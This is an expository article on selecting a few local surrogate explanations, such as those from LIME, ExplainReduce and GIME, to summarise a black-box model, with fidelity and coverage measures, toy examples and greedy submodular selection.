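# Choosing a Small Set of Local Surrogate Explanations to Summarise a Black-Box Model

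## Local surrogates and why a few are wanted

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complicated one near a single input. People use these explanations for models they cannot interpret directly, such as a random forest of a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights. Each surrogate explains one prediction. Understanding the whole model takes more than one, but nobody will read thousands, so researchers have looked for ways to pick or build a handful that together explain most of the model's behaviour.

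The complicated model is the black box, written $f$. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe a black box as a model whose users can feed in an input $x$ and observe the output $f(x)$ but can't see the internals. An explanation method that uses only these inputs and outputs works on any model.

A surrogate, written $g$, comes from a class of models that people can read, such as linear models with few terms, shallow decision trees or short if-then rules. It is fitted by ordinary supervised learning, with the outputs of $f$ as labels instead of the true answers. Its fidelity is therefore how closely it matches $f$, whether $f$ is right or wrong. If $f$ mistakes huskies for wolves, a faithful surrogate makes the same mistake, so it can help someone find the fault.

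A global surrogate is meant for every input, while a local one is meant for only part of the input space. The simpler $g$ has to be, the less closely it can match a complicated $f$ everywhere. Poyiadzi and colleagues present locality as a way to ease this trade-off, since over a smaller region a surrogate of the same complexity can match $f$ more closely, or a simpler one can match it equally well. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, then approximated it with logistic regressions (linear classifiers) fitted inside circles of different sizes around one input. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle but negative in the smaller ones, where the surrogates matched the network better. Someone who relied on the widest surrogate would have got the direction of that feature's effect wrong for that input. However, a surrogate fitted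 in a small circle applies to only a small part of the input space.

### How LIME fits one surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the most widely used ways to produce a local surrogate. More than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its many variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025). One of the original examples, a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism", illustrates the procedure well.

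LIME first represents the input in terms a person would recognise, whatever features $f$ uses. A message becomes a list of its words, and an image becomes a set of patches of similar pixels. LIME encodes these as a string of ones, $x'$, with one entry per word or patch. To perturb the input, it keeps a random selection of the entries and sets the rest to zero, which gives a new string $z'$. It then turns $z'$ back into a real input $z$ by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing patches. Tabular data have no obvious equivalent of a missing word, so Knab and colleagues explain that LIME replaces a switched-off feature with a reference value or one drawn from a suitable distribution.

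Next LIME queries the black box on every perturbed input and records $f(z)$, here the probability that the message belongs to "Atheism". This step takes the most time. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, but about ten minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

Some perturbed messages keep nearly all their words and others hardly any, and the latter are poor evidence about how $f$ behaves close to $x$. LIME therefore gives each sample a weight that falls with distance:

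$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance, for instance cosine distance for text, and $\sigma$ is a width that the user sets. A sample at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.37 and one at twice that distance about 0.02, so $\sigma$ largely determines what "local" means. The surrogate is then the solution of

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z,z'\in\mathcal{Z}}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

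$G$ is the class of permitted surrogates, in practice linear models $g(z')=w\cdot z'$ with one weight per word, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of perturbed samples. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps between black box and surrogate on these samples, each weighted by $\pi_x(z)$. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for surrogates with at most a fixed number of non-zero weights and to infinity for all others, so it acts as a hard cap. A softer version multiplies the penalty by a constant $\lambda$, which sets how much fidelity to give up for simplicity. Finding the exact optimum under the cap is intractable, so LIME approximates it by choosing features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then setting their weights by least squares.

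The newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, yet the surrogate for one of them put its weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the message headers, which its accuracy did not reveal.

### One surrogate is too few, thousands are too many

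A surrogate like that covers a single message. The obvious way to cover a whole dataset is to fit one surrogate for every input, and the resulting set can be called the pool. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) point out in *EXPLAINREDUCE* that a pool easily runs to hundreds or thousands of surrogates and overwhelms its users. Ribeiro and colleagues had already represented a person's time and patience as a budget, the number of explanations they are willing to look at. In their experiments with crowd workers, the budget was six or ten. Workers took 3.6 minutes on average to read ten explanations and mark suspicious words. At that pace, a pool of 1,000 would take six hours.

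Fitting a surrogate at every input also does not guarantee that each one is accurate. Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, measured the loss of LIME's surrogates on the inputs they were supposed to explain. On the Boston housing data, the loss averaged 0.26, or 0.16 with a variant of LIME that leaves continuous features as they are, while a single linear model for the whole dataset had a loss of 0.11. On a particle-physics dataset, LIME did better than the global model, with a loss of 0.85 against 1.19. The results are uneven because LIME fits $g$ to perturbed samples around $x$, many of which may look unlike real data, and nothing forces $g$ to agree with $f$ at $x$ itself.

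At the other extreme, a single surrogate for all inputs can be plainly false, and one small function is enough to see how. Let $f(x)=|x|$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, with every value equally likely, and let the surrogates be straight lines. The best single line is flat. Its slope is zero because $|x|$ climbs as steeply to the left of zero as to the right, and its height is the average of $|x|$, which is 0.5. Its mean squared error is

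$$E\bigl[(|x|-\tfrac12)^2\bigr]=E[x^2]-\tfrac14=\tfrac13-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}$$

or about 0.083. That may pass for a small number, but it equals the whole variance of $f$, so the line accounts for none of the variation. Anyone who read it as an explanation would conclude that $x$ has no influence on the output, when in fact the output changes at full rate everywhere except at zero. Two lines, $-x$ for negative inputs and $x$ for positive ones, reproduce $f$ exactly.

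Björklund and colleagues give a version with more features. Their black box returns the largest of three inputs, $\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)$, and ignores a fourth. Three linear models, each returning a different one of the three inputs, together explain it without error. A single linear model fitted to the same function has to give each of these inputs a weight of one third, although only one of them matters at any particular point.

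With real models, a global surrogate is not always the worse choice. On the Adult dataset, which is used to predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that one sparse linear model had a lower average loss on unseen inputs than the complete set of local surrogates. However, its loss was within their tolerance on only about 60% of the inputs, and the local surrogates did better on the data used to build them. A global surrogate can therefore have a low average loss and still give the wrong explanation for a large minority of inputs. It also seems that a pool of local surrogates can be more accurate on known inputs but lose that advantage when someone has to choose which one to use on a new input.

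### Much of a pool is redundant

Using a few surrogates, rather than one or thousands, helps only if many inputs can share the same surrogate, as they clearly can for $|x|$. Suppose we fit a line at each of 1,000 random inputs, using only the points within 0.1 of each input. For about 900 of them, this window does not cross zero, so the fitted line is exactly $-x$ or exactly $x$. The pool therefore contains two lines, each repeated hundreds of times, and about a hundred compromises between them from inputs near the kink.

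Seppäläinen and colleagues based their method, ExplainReduce, on the observation that something similar happens with real data. Where $f$ is reasonably smooth, similar inputs tend to have similar surrogates, so many surrogates in the pool explain a given input about equally well. They first noticed this in SLISEMAP, a method that fits one surrogate per input and lays the inputs out on a two-dimensional map. For most inputs, replacing the surrogate with that of any neighbour on the map hardly reduced fidelity. Some of this agreement is by design, since SLISEMAP places inputs next to each other when the same surrogate suits them. The original demonstration was also small. Björklund and colleagues plotted seven inputs from the Boston data and saw that some fitted only nearby surrogates, while others fitted surrogates in several separate parts of the map.

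The same paper reports a broader and more persuasive measurement, the share of all inputs on which each surrogate's loss stayed below a tolerance. The tolerance was chosen so that a single global model would pass on 30% of inputs. On the Boston data, with 404 inputs and a surrogate for each, the average SLISEMAP surrogate passed on 35%. Because this is an average over all pairs of surrogates and inputs, it also means that each input has, on average, about 140 surrogates that explain it within the tolerance. For LIME the share was 14%, or about 57 surrogates per input. The lowest share was 8%, for SHAP (a method that divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory) on air-quality data, which still leaves about 80 adequate surrogates per input in a pool of 1,000.

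So methods other than SLISEMAP also produce redundant surrogates, though the amount of redundancy depends heavily on how the surrogates were made. Averages like these don't show whether a few surrogates can cover every input, since a few inputs may have only one surrogate that fits. Seppäläinen and colleagues test this directly in ExplainReduce and report that on many problems five surrogates do as well, or nearly as well, as a pool of 500. Surrogates that fit equally well can still give different explanations. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ tie for the largest value in the $\max$ example, "the output is $x_1$" and "the output is $x_2$" are equally accurate there, but they name different causes.

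### The problem and its two demands

*Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, by Gao, Wang and colleagues, defines the problem for a dataset of $N$ inputs, a black box $f$ and a budget $K$, the largest number of explanations that the user can examine. (In the LIME paper, $K$ is the number of features in one explanation.) The task is to find $K$ surrogates and the region where each applies. Setting $K=N$ amounts to using a separate local surrogate for every input, and setting $K=1$ amounts to using a single global one. Some methods select the $K$ surrogates from an existing pool, as LIME's "submodular pick" does, while others, including Gao and colleagues' GIME, learn the surrogates and regions together.

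They derive the task from what people want from explanations in practice, which is to understand the model's overall behaviour faithfully with limited mental effort and to predict what it will do on inputs they have not seen. They connect these goals with a standard account of memory, in which people encode information, store it and later retrieve it. A single local explanation helps with encoding. People can store a short list of explanations that is true of most inputs, and a clear statement of where each one applies lets them retrieve the right one.

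For example, for a model that predicts the fuel economy of cars, GIME returned four linear surrogates, each covering a group of cars. The largest group, with 43% of the cars, consists of American cars with many cylinders. The others are American cars with few cylinders, Japanese cars with small displacement, and European cars with low acceleration values. The number of cylinders matters to the prediction in the largest group and the Japanese group, but hardly at all in the other two.

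Gao and colleagues object that earlier selection methods fall short on the first demand because they rely on assumptions about which explanations are representative, and never optimise the fidelity of the chosen ones over all the data. The objection is fair for LIME's pick, which selects explanations by the features they contain, but does not apply to ExplainReduce, a later method that can choose surrogates directly by their loss.

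The second demand is harder to meet, and a set of surrogates can meet the first without meeting it. On known inputs, a user can run every chosen surrogate, compare the results with $f(x)$ and keep the closest. This is impossible for a new input, because $f(x)$ is what the user is trying to predict. Suppose the user knows that $|x|$ consists of the lines $-x$ and $x$, but not which side each belongs to. At $x=0.3$, the line $x$ is exact, but $-x$ is off by 0.6, which is a larger error than the flat line's.

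## What it means for a set of surrogates to be faithful

As the lines $-x$ and $x$ show, a set of surrogates can be exact or badly wrong depending on which surrogate the user picks. A measure of fidelity for a set therefore needs a way to score one surrogate on one input and a way to decide which surrogate to score.

### Scoring one surrogate

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) scores the fidelity of a surrogate $g$ with standard measures of predictive accuracy, taking the outputs of the black box $f$ as the correct answers. If $f$ returns a number, the usual loss is the squared error, $(f(x)-g(x))^2$. If $f$ returns a label, the simplest measure is label agreement, the share of inputs on which $g$ and $f$ give the same label.

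Many classifiers return probabilities, and label agreement discards most of that information. Suppose $f$ gives a class a probability of 0.9 and $g$ gives it 0.6. The labels agree, although the two models differ a good deal. If $f$ gives 0.51 and $g$ gives 0.49, the labels disagree, although the models are almost identical. For this reason, Björklund and colleagues compare the probabilities themselves, using the squared Hellinger distance:

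$$H^2(p,q)=\frac12\sum_{c}\left(\sqrt{p_c}-\sqrt{q_c}\right)^2=1-\sum_c\sqrt{p_c\,q_c}$$

Here $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that $f$ and $g$ give to class $c$. The distance is 0 when the two models give every class the same probability, and 1 when no class gets a positive probability from both. With two classes, the distance is 0.065 if $f$ gives one class a probability of 0.9 and $g$ gives it 0.6, but only 0.0002 if the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. The better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit, so the average can become infinite if, on a single input, $g$ gives zero probability to a class that $f$ gives a positive probability.

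Label agreement also misleads when one class is rare. If $f$ answers "yes" on 5% of inputs, a surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with it on the other 95%. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites work that deals with this by computing fidelity separately for each class.

Faithfulness also depends on where $g$ is compared with $f$. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) distinguishes point-fidelity, which compares them only at the input $x$, from neighbourhood-fidelity, which averages the loss over points around $x$. At $x=0.3$, the constant 0.3 equals $|x|$, but it wrongly predicts that the output stays the same when $x$ changes. Its mean squared error over the points within 0.1 of $x$ is 0.0033, while the line $x$ still has zero error. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018), which introduced a method called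 MAPLE, estimates neighbourhood-fidelity by drawing five random points around each test input.

Papers use different names for these measures. Seppäläinen and colleagues call their average loss "fidelity", so lower fidelity is better, which they admit is somewhat paradoxical. They call a surrogate's average loss on the nearest neighbours of its input "instability", while Björklund and colleagues count it as a form of fidelity. Others report $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average output of $f$.

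### Fidelity is not accuracy

None of these measures uses the true labels, so a surrogate can match the model much better than it predicts those labels. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, and it had an $R^2$ of 0.87 on the true costs. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs matched them with an $R^2$ of 0.92, but its $R^2$ on the true costs was only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of ordinary linear regression.

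These are single figures from one dataset, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the highest and lowest incomes. A linear surrogate matched the network about equally well in middle-income and high-income areas, with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.65 in both. The surrogate predicted true prices worse than the network in middle-income areas but better in high-income areas, because the network did badly there.

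A high fidelity score is therefore not evidence that the black box is right or that the surrogate could replace it, but the surrogate can still be a good explanation.

### Three ways to score a set

With several surrogates, someone has to decide which one counts for each input. Seppäläinen and colleagues use best-fit assignment, which gives each input the chosen surrogate with the lowest loss on it. For a set $S$ and $n$ known inputs, the average loss is

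$$\mathcal L(S)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \min_{i\in S}\ \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for a single input, such as the squared error. Adding a surrogate to $S$ can never raise this average, because each input keeps its old surrogate unless the new one fits better.

Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020), in *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, judge a set by its worst member. Each of their surrogates comes with a region, a ball of some radius around the input it was built for. They measure label agreement inside each ball and take the lowest value as the fidelity of the set:

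$$\mathrm{Fid}(S)=\min_{i\in S}\ \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{x\in D_i}\mathbf 1\bigl[g_i(x)=f(x)\bigr]$$

$D_i$ is the set of known inputs inside the ball of surrogate $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels agree and 0 otherwise. The average was considered, but the minimum was chosen with medical applications in mind, where every patient is owed a certain standard of care. Inputs outside all the balls do not affect this score.

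Gao and colleagues score a set on inputs the user has not seen, where best-fit assignment is not available. GIME computes from $x$ alone a probability that each surrogate applies, and their simulated user picks the surrogate with the highest one. Writing $k(x)$ for that choice, they score

$$\sum_{x}\ \sum_{x'\in N(x)}\omega(x,x')\,M\bigl(f(x'),g_{k(x)}(x')\bigr)$$

over the test inputs $x$. $N(x)$ contains ten points around $x$, $\omega$ gives more weight to the closer ones, as in LIME, and $M$ is either an error or label agreement.

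This is a version of generalised fidelity, which is fidelity on unseen inputs when a rule assigns the surrogate. Other papers use simpler rules. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) finds the known input closest to each test input, uses that input's surrogate and reports the $R^2$. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022) gives both ordinary fidelity, which uses the explanation built for the test input itself, and generalised fidelity, which uses the explanation built for its nearest neighbour.

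A small invented case shows how much the choice matters. Take ten inputs, numbered 1 to 10 along a line, and two sets of two surrogates each:

- In set A, surrogate A1 applies to inputs 1–8 and agrees with $f$ on 1–9. Surrogate A2 applies to inputs 9 and 10 and agrees with $f$ only on 10.
- In set B, surrogate B1 applies to inputs 1–5 and agrees with $f$ on 1–4 and on 10. Surrogate B2 applies to inputs 6–10 and agrees with $f$ on 5–9.

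To keep the arithmetic simple, let each neighbourhood contain only its input, and let the assignment rule pick the surrogate whose region contains that input.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement under best-fit assignment | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement of the worst surrogate in its region | 50% | 80% |
| Agreement under the assignment rule | 90% | 80% |

The two sets score the same under best-fit assignment, because in both of them every input has some surrogate that agrees with $f$. B is better when each set is judged by its worst surrogate, since A2 is wrong on half of its region. But that region holds only two inputs, so A is better under the assignment rule.

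Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, propose a compromise between the average and the minimum. They measure how often each surrogate disagrees with $f$ in its region, then report the share of inputs whose surrogate has an error rate at or above a threshold. They argue that an average would hide the difference between a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones. If 10% of inputs have surrogates that are wrong half the time and the rest have perfect ones, the average error is 5%, the same as if every surrogate were wrong 5% of the time. With a 20% threshold, the first case scores 10% and the second scores zero.

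### Coverage by loss and coverage by distance

A surrogate that fits a single input can have perfect fidelity and be of no use for any other. Björklund and colleagues measure coverage for this reason, remarking that otherwise solutions would be trivial to find. For a set, Seppäläinen and colleagues define coverage by a loss tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$C(S,\varepsilon)=\frac1n\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,j:\ \min_{i\in S}\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),f(x_j)\bigr)\le\varepsilon\,\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

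An input counts once towards a set's coverage, however many surrogates explain it. A set can cover far more inputs than any one of its surrogates. Three surrogates that each cover 35% of the inputs may together cover all of them, or only 35% if they all cover the same inputs.

Li and colleagues instead count an input as covered if it lies inside the ball of at least one chosen surrogate. This definition does not involve the black box $f$, so an input can count as covered even if the surrogate gets it wrong. Gao and colleagues also define coverage without $f$, by requiring that the assignment probability of at least one surrogate reach a threshold. The $K$ probabilities for an input add up to one, so at least one is always $1/K$ or more, and any threshold at or below $1/K$ covers every input.

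Loose settings can inflate coverage just as easily under the other definitions. With a squared-error tolerance of 0.01, the flat line at 0.5, the misleading global surrogate for $|x|$, covers only the 20% of inputs where $|x|$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A tolerance of 0.04 raises its coverage to 40%, and one of 0.25 raises it to 100%, although the line still shows no effect of $x$. When coverage is defined by distance, a wide ball also inflates it. The line $x$, built at the input 0.5 with a radius of 1.5, covers every input from $-1$ to $1$, although it is wrong for all the negative ones.

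There is no natural value for either setting. By default, Seppäläinen and colleagues set the tolerance at the 30th percentile of the black box's own training losses. A less accurate black box therefore gets a looser tolerance, which makes coverage figures hard to compare between models. In their tests, moving the tolerance between the 10th and 50th percentiles hardly changed the fidelity of the selected sets on unseen inputs. The selection may be robust to the tolerance, but the reported coverage still depends on it, because loosening the tolerance can raise coverage and never lowers it.

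For distance, the obvious safeguard is to tie the radius to fidelity. Li and colleagues treat the radii as given but require every chosen surrogate to reach a minimum fidelity. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest hypercube around an input in which its explanation stays above a chosen level of fidelity with high probability, so the width depends on how $f$ behaves. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting how the neighbourhood is defined alongside the coverage, which at least lets readers spot a generous definition.

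### How complexity, fidelity and coverage interact

Poyiadzi and colleagues extended the half-moons example by fitting 500 logistic regressions at each of many radii, using a new sample of 200 points from a sphere around the same input for each fit. As the radius grew, the surrogates tended to agree less with the black box and differed slightly more from one another. One coefficient again changed sign between narrow and wide surrogates, which shows that the earlier reversal was not due to one particular sample.

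They also let complexity vary, using decision trees to imitate a neural network that separates points arranged in circles. Trees of unlimited size matched the network well at every radius, but they became simpler as the sphere shrank. On a diabetes dataset, they used logistic regressions with a penalty that removes weak features. In smaller spheres, the regressions could generally match the black box more closely and, when the penalty was strong, use fewer features.

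In practice, a user can fix two of the three quantities and optimise the third, for instance by finding the most accurate linear surrogate with five features inside a given radius. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that between two surrogates of equal accuracy and complexity, the one with the wider region is preferable because it is more general. Their experiments are small, and they explain one input at a time. A radius is also only a rough proxy for the share of inputs covered, since a large sphere in an empty part of the input space may contain no real inputs.

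Shrinking the region also makes a surrogate's fidelity harder to check, because the check requires other inputs that fall inside the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs, with their outputs and explanations, needs more data the smaller the regions are. In high dimensions, the regions are often exponentially small. If 20 features are spread uniformly, a box half as wide as the data along each feature contains about one input in a million. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) supports this negative result with further theory. This is less of a problem for someone who can query $f$ freely and generate points inside the region, as LIME does.

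Several surrogates can together cover most inputs while each covers only a small region. However, the user has to read $K$ surrogates and work out which one applies.

### Constants that score perfectly

Best-fit assignment leaves out the second of these costs. An extreme example, which follows directly from the definition and does not come from any of these papers, shows how much that matters. Suppose $f$ returns either 0 or 1, and the set consists of two constants, "always 0" and "always 1". For every $x$, one of them equals $f(x)$, so the average loss under best-fit assignment is zero and coverage by loss is 100% at any tolerance. But the same two constants get this perfect score for every two-class black box, so they cannot explain anything about a particular one, and all the information is in the assignment, which is $f$ itself.

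Numerical outputs don't prevent this. If $f$ returns values between 0 and 1, place $K$ constants at

$$\frac{1}{2K},\ \frac{3}{2K},\ \dots,\ \frac{2K-1}{2K}$$

Neighbouring constants are $1/K$ apart, so every output lies within $1/(2K)$ of one of them. With five constants, the error is at most 0.1. For $|x|$ with $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mean squared error is $1/(12K^2)$. One constant gives 0.083, the loss of the flat line. Five constants, none of which contains the variable $x$, give 0.0033, an $R^2$ of 0.96.

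Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly point out that if a single surrogate's region contains only the input itself, a constant has zero loss there. They call such explanations "obviously worthless".

ExplainReduce selects from a pool of surrogates that methods such as LIME or SLISEMAP fitted to $f$. Their coefficients normally reflect how the output changes around some input, which makes the trick less likely under best-fit assignment but doesn't rule it out. Where $f$ is flat, a well-fitted local surrogate is nearly constant. A confident classifier gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most inputs, so its pool may well contain nearly constant surrogates close to each value, and the average loss doesn't penalise selecting them.

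A better defence is to score the set on unseen inputs, using a rule that assigns a surrogate to each one. Suppose the five constants for $|x|$ come from the inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the rule gives each new input the constant from the nearest of these. The error stays small for positive inputs, but every negative input gets the constant 0.1. The mean squared error rises from 0.0033 to 0.123, which is higher than the flat line's error.

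However, this works only if the rule is simple. Seppäläinen and colleagues give a new input the surrogate that fits its nearest neighbour among all the known inputs. With 1,000 known values of $x$, the nearest one is typically about 0.001 away, so the five constants would keep almost all of their excellent score. But that score would depend on the list of known inputs, which no user can hold in mind. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* scores LIME's submodular pick by looking for the nearest neighbour only among the selected examples, which is closer to what a reader of the summary could do.

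A constant can also be useful as an explanation. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, explains a prediction with a constant and a box-shaped region in which $f$ mostly returns that value. Because the region is part of the explanation, a reader can check whether a new input falls inside it.

### Which measure to use

The right measure depends on what someone wants to know about the set.

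| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does every known input have a surrogate that fits it? | Average loss under best-fit assignment, with coverage by loss tolerance |
| Can a reader trust each surrogate within its stated region? | Fidelity of the worst surrogate, with coverage by distance |
| Can a reader predict $f$ on new inputs? | Generalised fidelity, with a rule the reader could apply |
| Is the black box right? | Accuracy on true labels |

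On the same inputs, and with the same loss for each input, no assignment rule can have a lower loss than best-fit assignment. The difference between a rule's loss and the best-fit loss is the loss added by choosing a surrogate without knowing $f(x)$. This difference is zero for the lines $-x$ and $x$ if the user knows to switch at zero, and about 0.12 for the five constants when the rule uses only the five selected inputs.

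## Selecting surrogates from a pool step by step

A measure of fidelity or coverage can be used to compare sets of surrogates, but trying every set is rarely practical, since a pool of 500 surrogates contains about 255 billion different sets of five. LIME's submodular pick and ExplainReduce both use a greedy algorithm instead. It adds one surrogate at a time, always the one that improves the set most, and never removes one. The two methods measure improvement differently.

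### LIME's submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to show users a few explanations that together contain as many of the model's important features as possible, with little repetition. They fit a LIME surrogate to every input and put the weights into a matrix $W$, with one row per input and one column per feature. The entry $W_{ij}=|w_{ij}|$ is the size of the weight that surrogate $i$ gives to feature $j$, without its sign. The importance of a feature is then

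$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_{ij}}$$

A feature that appears in many explanations gets a high importance, although the square root dampens the effect. If all the weights are equal, a word that appears in 100 explanations is ten times as important as a word that appears in one. The score of a set $S$ is the total importance of the features that appear in it:

$$c(S)=\sum_{j} I_j\,\mathbf 1\bigl[W_{ij}>0\text{ for some }i\in S\bigr]$$

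Each feature counts once toward the score, even if several of the chosen surrogates use it. Ribeiro and colleagues call this score coverage, but it measures coverage of features rather than inputs.

Suppose that four newsgroup messages have surrogates with these weights:

| | "Posting" | "Host" | "God" | "Church" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Message 2 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
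| Message 3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Message 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Importance | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Messages 1 and 2 tie for the highest score, 1.6, because both contain "Posting" and "Host". If the algorithm picks message 1 first, message 2 adds nothing, message 3 adds 0.6 for "God", and message 4 adds 1.1 for "God" and "Church". With a budget of two, the user therefore sees messages 1 and 4, which together contain all four words.

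The columns have to mean the same thing in every row, which is true for words but not for image patches, since a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as their colours, but leave this to future work.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick with simulated users who had to choose between two classifiers of book or DVD reviews. They added ten artificial features that were linked to the correct answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained random forests until they found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The simulated user looked at a few explanations from each classifier, distrusted any artificial features in them, and chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on those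 features. Across 800 runs, simulated users chose the better classifier more often when submodular pick selected the explanations than when they were selected at random, especially when there were only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same advantage with human users.

This is good evidence that the pick reveals suspicious features. However, the simulated user succeeds by spotting bad features, so a method that shows as many features as possible is bound to help. The experiment doesn't test whether the chosen surrogates match the black box on the rest of the data.

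The outputs of $f$ influence the weights in $W$, but the algorithm never compares a surrogate's outputs with those of $f$, so a surrogate that fits badly counts as much as one that fits well. For $|x|$, there is only one feature, so whichever line the algorithm picks first gets the full score and every other line adds nothing. The second line could just as easily be a copy of the first as the line for the other half of the inputs, because $W$ doesn't keep the signs that distinguish $-x$ from $x$.

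Another problem is that the algorithm favours surrogates that use many features. For the black box that returns the largest of three inputs, a surrogate that gives each input a weight of one third contains all three features. If it is in the pool, the algorithm picks it before the three surrogates that are exact in their own regions. LIME caps the number of features in each surrogate, which limits this preference but doesn't remove it.

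### ExplainReduce's loss matrix and three objectives

Seppäläinen and colleagues replace the matrix of weights with a matrix of losses. For $m$ surrogates and $n$ known inputs, ExplainReduce computes

$$L_{ij}=\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),\,f(x_j)\bigr)$$

Row $i$ shows how well surrogate $i$ does on every input, including those it was not fitted to. The selection uses only this matrix, so it works for regression and classification, and for linear models and rules, as long as each surrogate can produce an output for any input.

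The user chooses one of three objectives. Maximum coverage looks for the $K$ surrogates with the highest $C(S,\varepsilon)$, the share of inputs on which at least one of them has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. Minimum loss looks for the $K$ surrogates with the lowest $\mathcal L(S)$, the average loss under best-fit assignment. The balanced objective combines the two:

$$U(S)=\lambda\,C(S,\varepsilon)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L(S)}{\mathcal L_0}$$

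Here $\mathcal L_0$ is the starting loss, assigned to having no surrogates. The fraction is the share of that loss that the set removes. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and defaults to 0.5.

Maximising coverage and minimising average loss can select different surrogates. Suppose surrogate A has a loss of 0.05 on five inputs and 6 on a sixth, while surrogate B has a loss of 0.2 on all six. With a tolerance of 0.1, A covers five inputs and B covers none, so maximising coverage selects A. Minimising average loss selects B, whose average is 0.2, compared with 1.04 for A. The results differ because coverage doesn't depend on how large the loss is on uncovered inputs, whereas a single large loss can dominate the average.

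For all three objectives, the algorithm is the same loop:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For every surrogate not yet in the set, calculate how much the objective would improve if it were added.
3. Add the surrogate with the largest improvement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set contains $K$ surrogates.

ExplainReduce then matches the known inputs with the chosen surrogates by best-fit assignment. For 500 surrogates, 500 inputs and a budget of five, the loop needs about 1.25 million loss comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

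### A case where the greedy choice is wrong

The best first choice is not always part of the best set. Take three surrogates and six inputs, with a budget of two and a tolerance of 0.1:

| Surrogate | Losses on inputs 1–6 | Inputs covered | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | 4 | 0.333 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.45 |

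A covers the most inputs and has the lowest average loss, so the algorithm takes it first under every objective. B would then add input 1 and C would add input 6, so they tie. Suppose the algorithm takes B. The set {A, B} covers five of the six inputs, and its losses are 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.167.

The set {B, C} covers all six inputs with no loss. The algorithm cannot reach it because it never removes A. A is a decent compromise for the middle inputs, but it adds nothing to a set that contains both B and C. The lines fitted near the kink of $|x|$ are similar compromises.

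### Diminishing returns

The greedy algorithm can miss the best set, but its loss is limited because all these objectives have diminishing returns. *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*, a short tutorial, calls the value an item adds to a set its marginal gain. A function is submodular if an item's marginal gain for a set is at least as large as its gain for any larger set containing that set. It is monotone if adding an item never lowers the value.

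Coverage is both submodular and monotone. Let $S$ be a set of surrogates, let $T$ be a larger set that contains all of $S$, and let $v$ be a surrogate in neither. Adding $v$ to a set gains the inputs that $v$ covers and the set doesn't. Any input that $T$ leaves uncovered is also uncovered by $S$, so $v$ gains at least as many inputs when added to $S$ as when added to $T$. This makes coverage submodular. Coverage is also monotone because adding a surrogate never uncovers an input. The same argument applies to submodular pick, with features in place of inputs and each feature weighted by its importance.

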